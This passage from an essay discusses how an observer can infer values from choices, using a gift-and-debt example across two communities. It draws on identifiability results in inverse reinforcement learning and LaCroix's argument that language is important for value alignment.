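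The observer can also remove the debt in several ways. The giver might stay anonymous or say that the gift repays a kindness from the recipient's grandfather, or the elder might make an announcement. Each method could have a side effect, since anonymous goods may look stolen, a story about a grandfather may flatter the recipient, and people may feel obliged to please the elder. But these side effects would be unlikely to raise acceptance by the same amount. If all three methods brought acceptance close to 88 percent, the best explanation would be that each had removed the debt.

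### Values that stay the same when circumstances change

Sometimes a government or a change in the weather does what an experimenter could not. An example is the law in B that cancels gift debts overnight. Let t be the reward for taking the goods and o the reward for being in debt the next day, which again counts half. Before the law, 27 percent accept, so

t + 0.5 × o = −1

If 88 percent accept after the law, t = 2 and therefore o = −6, so people dislike owing and not taking.

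Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, choice shares leave one free number for each situation, because n situations and k actions involve n × k rewards but the shares supply only n × (k − 1) independent figures. They also prove that an observer who sees people act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards up to a single constant added to all of them. Observing people under two different discount factors can have the same effect.

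The environments must differ in a way that changes the observer's equation. If B differed only in the colour of the wrapping paper, the observer would get the same equation twice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact condition under which two people with the same rewards, acting in different environments, reveal those rewards up to a constant.

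The theorem requires the observer to know the dynamics, the chances that each action leads to each situation. Cao and colleagues show how she could estimate these by counting what follows each action over a long period. That works for events such as a giver returning to ask a favour. But if "being in debt" is one of the situations, she cannot count how often it follows a gift until she knows whether gifts create debts. She therefore needs to know what actions mean before she can use the theorem to work out values.

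The people she observes must also know the dynamics, so that their beliefs match the real chances. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*. If people in B refuse because they expect half of all givers to return and ask for a favour, she can count how many do. If hardly any return, either the explanation is wrong or people in B have mistaken expectations, perhaps from stories their grandparents told. Assuming rational expectations rules out the second possibility without evidence.

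What she must assume also depends on which two environments she compares. If she compares B before and after the law, she only has to assume that people in B kept the same values. If she compares A with B, she has to assume that the communities share their values, which is part of what she wants to find out. She can still test this assumption. With ten situations and three actions, the two communities supply 40 independent figures for only 30 rewards, so there may be no set of rewards that fits both. If none fits, A and B have different values, or she has misunderstood what some actions lead to, or people do not choose as her model assumes.

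Even within B, values may change along with the law. People who no longer have to fear debts may stop teaching their children to avoid them, so the observer should measure acceptance soon after the change. If the government later repeals the law, she can check whether acceptance returns to 27 percent. If it stays high, either people have come to mind debts less or the old custom did not return after the repeal.

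Amin and Singh show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an observer who can choose the environments needs few of them, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Doubling the number of situations adds a roughly fixed number of environments. When her choice is limited, they recommend picking the environment that will rule out the most remaining reward functions. In the gift case, she would make the offers on which the remaining readings differ most. But nobody can redesign a community's customs to suit an experiment, as a programmer can redesign a maze.

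### People who belong to both communities

Someone who grew up partly in community A and partly in community B may be able to say whether accepting a gift creates a debt in each community. She applies the same idea of debt to both, so the observer does not have to match a word from A with a word from B.

Her choices may be even more useful than her report. Suppose the observer makes the same offer to a group of such people in A and again in B. If they accept in A and refuse in B, the difference probably comes from what the gift counts as or what they expect to happen, since their values are unlikely to change whenever they cross the border. If each person makes the same choice in both places, and those raised mainly in B refuse more often, the difference is more likely to be in values.

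These people may not be typical of either community. A woman who left B because she hated its customs may exaggerate them, and her idea of debt may be one that only migrants have. She may also accept gifts in A just to fit in. The observer should therefore compare people who moved from A to B with people who moved the other way. She can also ask them to predict how their neighbours will respond to offers nobody has made yet. She can then make the offers and give more weight to people who predicted correctly in both communities than to people who only sound confident.

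### What asking people adds

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that one party cannot reliably serve another's values in complex circumstances unless the two can communicate in language. He writes mainly about AI but means the claim to apply to people too.

LaCroix treats value alignment as a *principal–agent problem*, which can arise when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. An earlier draft of the argument, LaCroix (2022), *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a customer ordering groceries online. The customer wants fresh food and the grocer wants to get rid of food that is about to expire, but their conflicting aims are a problem only because the customer cannot see what the grocer picks.

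He argues that missing information matters more than conflicting aims. Economists have shown that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal wants, even if their aims conflict. Without information, people can fail even if they want the same thing. Suppose two players both win a prize if one guesses the number the other has chosen. They will probably lose unless they can communicate. The more complicated the missing information, the richer the means of communication has to be. Language is uniquely rich because people can combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of new sentences.

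LaCroix doubts that observing people's behaviour could replace asking them what they want, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour and people do not always do what is best for them. Asking is also much faster, and watching may take too long when a mistake would be serious.

The argument gives good reasons to ask, but it does not quite show that language is necessary. LaCroix acknowledges that the result about contracts holds in an idealised model. Even if hard problems require a rich means of communication, something other than language might be rich enough. He says his arguments at least make it plausible that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

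The gift example supports that weaker claim. If people in A don't mind owing, the observer cannot tell from their choices that a gift leaves them in debt. But if the observer asks a man there whether he owes the giver anything, he may say that he does, and that owing is no reason for him to choose differently.

She still has to interpret his answer. LaCroix himself says that language is not sufficient and depends on shared meanings. If the word she takes to mean "owe" means only that the man is grateful, she has learned much less than she thinks. Quine's linguist had the same difficulty when asking about rabbits.

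Even so, she can get evidence from conversation that she cannot get from observing choices. She can ask about cases that have never happened, such as whether the man's son would inherit the obligation. He can explain distinctions she had not thought of, as the Maasai men did when they told Cronk that osotua gifts were different from debts. He can also correct her. If she says, "So you have to give him something back", he may answer, "Only if he ate in my house." When someone refuses a gift, the observer cannot learn from the refusal that she has described it wrongly.

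Each answer also limits how she can interpret the others. If "owe" means "be grateful", a man who has repaid a loan should often still say that he owes the lender. If he says that he no longer owes anything, she should probably go back to translating the word as "owe". She could keep "be grateful" by reinterpreting "repaid", but the new meaning would have to fit everything else he says about repayment.

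People can also be wrong about why they act, or describe how they think people ought to behave instead of how they do. The observer should therefore check their explanations against what people do. If the man says that nobody in A owes anything for a gift from a guest, she can see whether hosts there ever repay such a gift.

LaCroix doubts that the language models he discusses could take part in such conversations. He argues that they learn which words are likely to follow others, and that people then read meaning into the results. But he allows that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems. In the gift example, one could test this by checking whether a model that had interviewed people in B could predict which new offers they would refuse.

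### Whether the argument is circular

The observer has assumed something about meanings or values at every step, so a sceptic may say that her conclusions only restate her assumptions. This is true if she has a single anchor. If she assumes that the goods are worth +2 in B, the total of −1 means that owing is worth −3. If she had assumed +5, owing would be worth −6. Some value for owing will always fit, so she cannot learn from the choice that her anchor is wrong.

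A second anchor can conflict with the first. Suppose a stranger in B offers to mend people's roofs, and accepting seems to create the same debt as accepting the goods. The observer assumes a mended roof is worth +4 in both communities. In B, 95 percent accept, so the offer's total value is about +3.

From the goods: 2 + w = −1, so w = −3

From the roof: 4 + w = 3, so w = −1

Owing cannot be worth both −3 and −1 if the debt is the same and people feel the same about it each time, so at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong. She may have misjudged the value of the goods or the roof, or the two offers may create different debts.

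A third offer could help her find the mistake. Suppose she assumes that a sack of seed is worth +1, and observes that 12 percent of people in B accept one when it creates the same debt. The total is about −2, which again makes owing worth −3. She now has a reason to look more closely at the roof. If she finds that it rains much more in B than in A, a mended roof may well be worth +6 there, and all three offers would give the same value for owing.

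She might instead have found that neighbours in B have a duty to mend roofs, so accepting this help creates a smaller debt or none. Then the mistake would have been about meaning. The conflict between the anchors shows only that something is wrong, so she needs other evidence, such as rainfall records or what people say about roofs, to find out what.

The three-offer formula can reveal mistakes in the same way. Suppose that in A refusing a gift is an insult worth −3, the goods are worth −1 and owing is worth −1. The log-odds are −1 for anonymous goods, +2 for the ordinary offer and +1 for the offer with a stated debt. The formula then gives d = 1.5, but d should be 0 or 1, or perhaps something in between if people in A disagree about whether gifts create debts. The observer can therefore infer that accepting or refusing involves something she has left out.

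This partly answers the sceptic. The interpreter is not free to reach any conclusion she likes, because the choices of people in B can contradict her assumptions taken together. It is still fair to call the method a form of charity, since Davidson's interpreter also revises her translations when they fail to fit together.

Even if every anchor gave the same value for owing, that value could be wrong. The goods, the roof and the seed all came from strangers. If people in B value dealing with strangers at −2 and owing at only −1, all three offers will make owing seem worth −3. To find this mistake, the observer needs an offer that creates a debt to a friend, or one from a stranger that creates no debt. She can never be sure that she has tried every kind of offer that matters.

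Even without such a mistake, some questions would remain open, because the relabelled readings would still fit. She could say that people in B dislike owing, and that this dislike is one and a half times as strong as their liking for the goods. But to say that it is stronger than the same dislike in A, she would have to assume a common scale. And a disagreement between two observers of A might still be only about how to use the word "debt".
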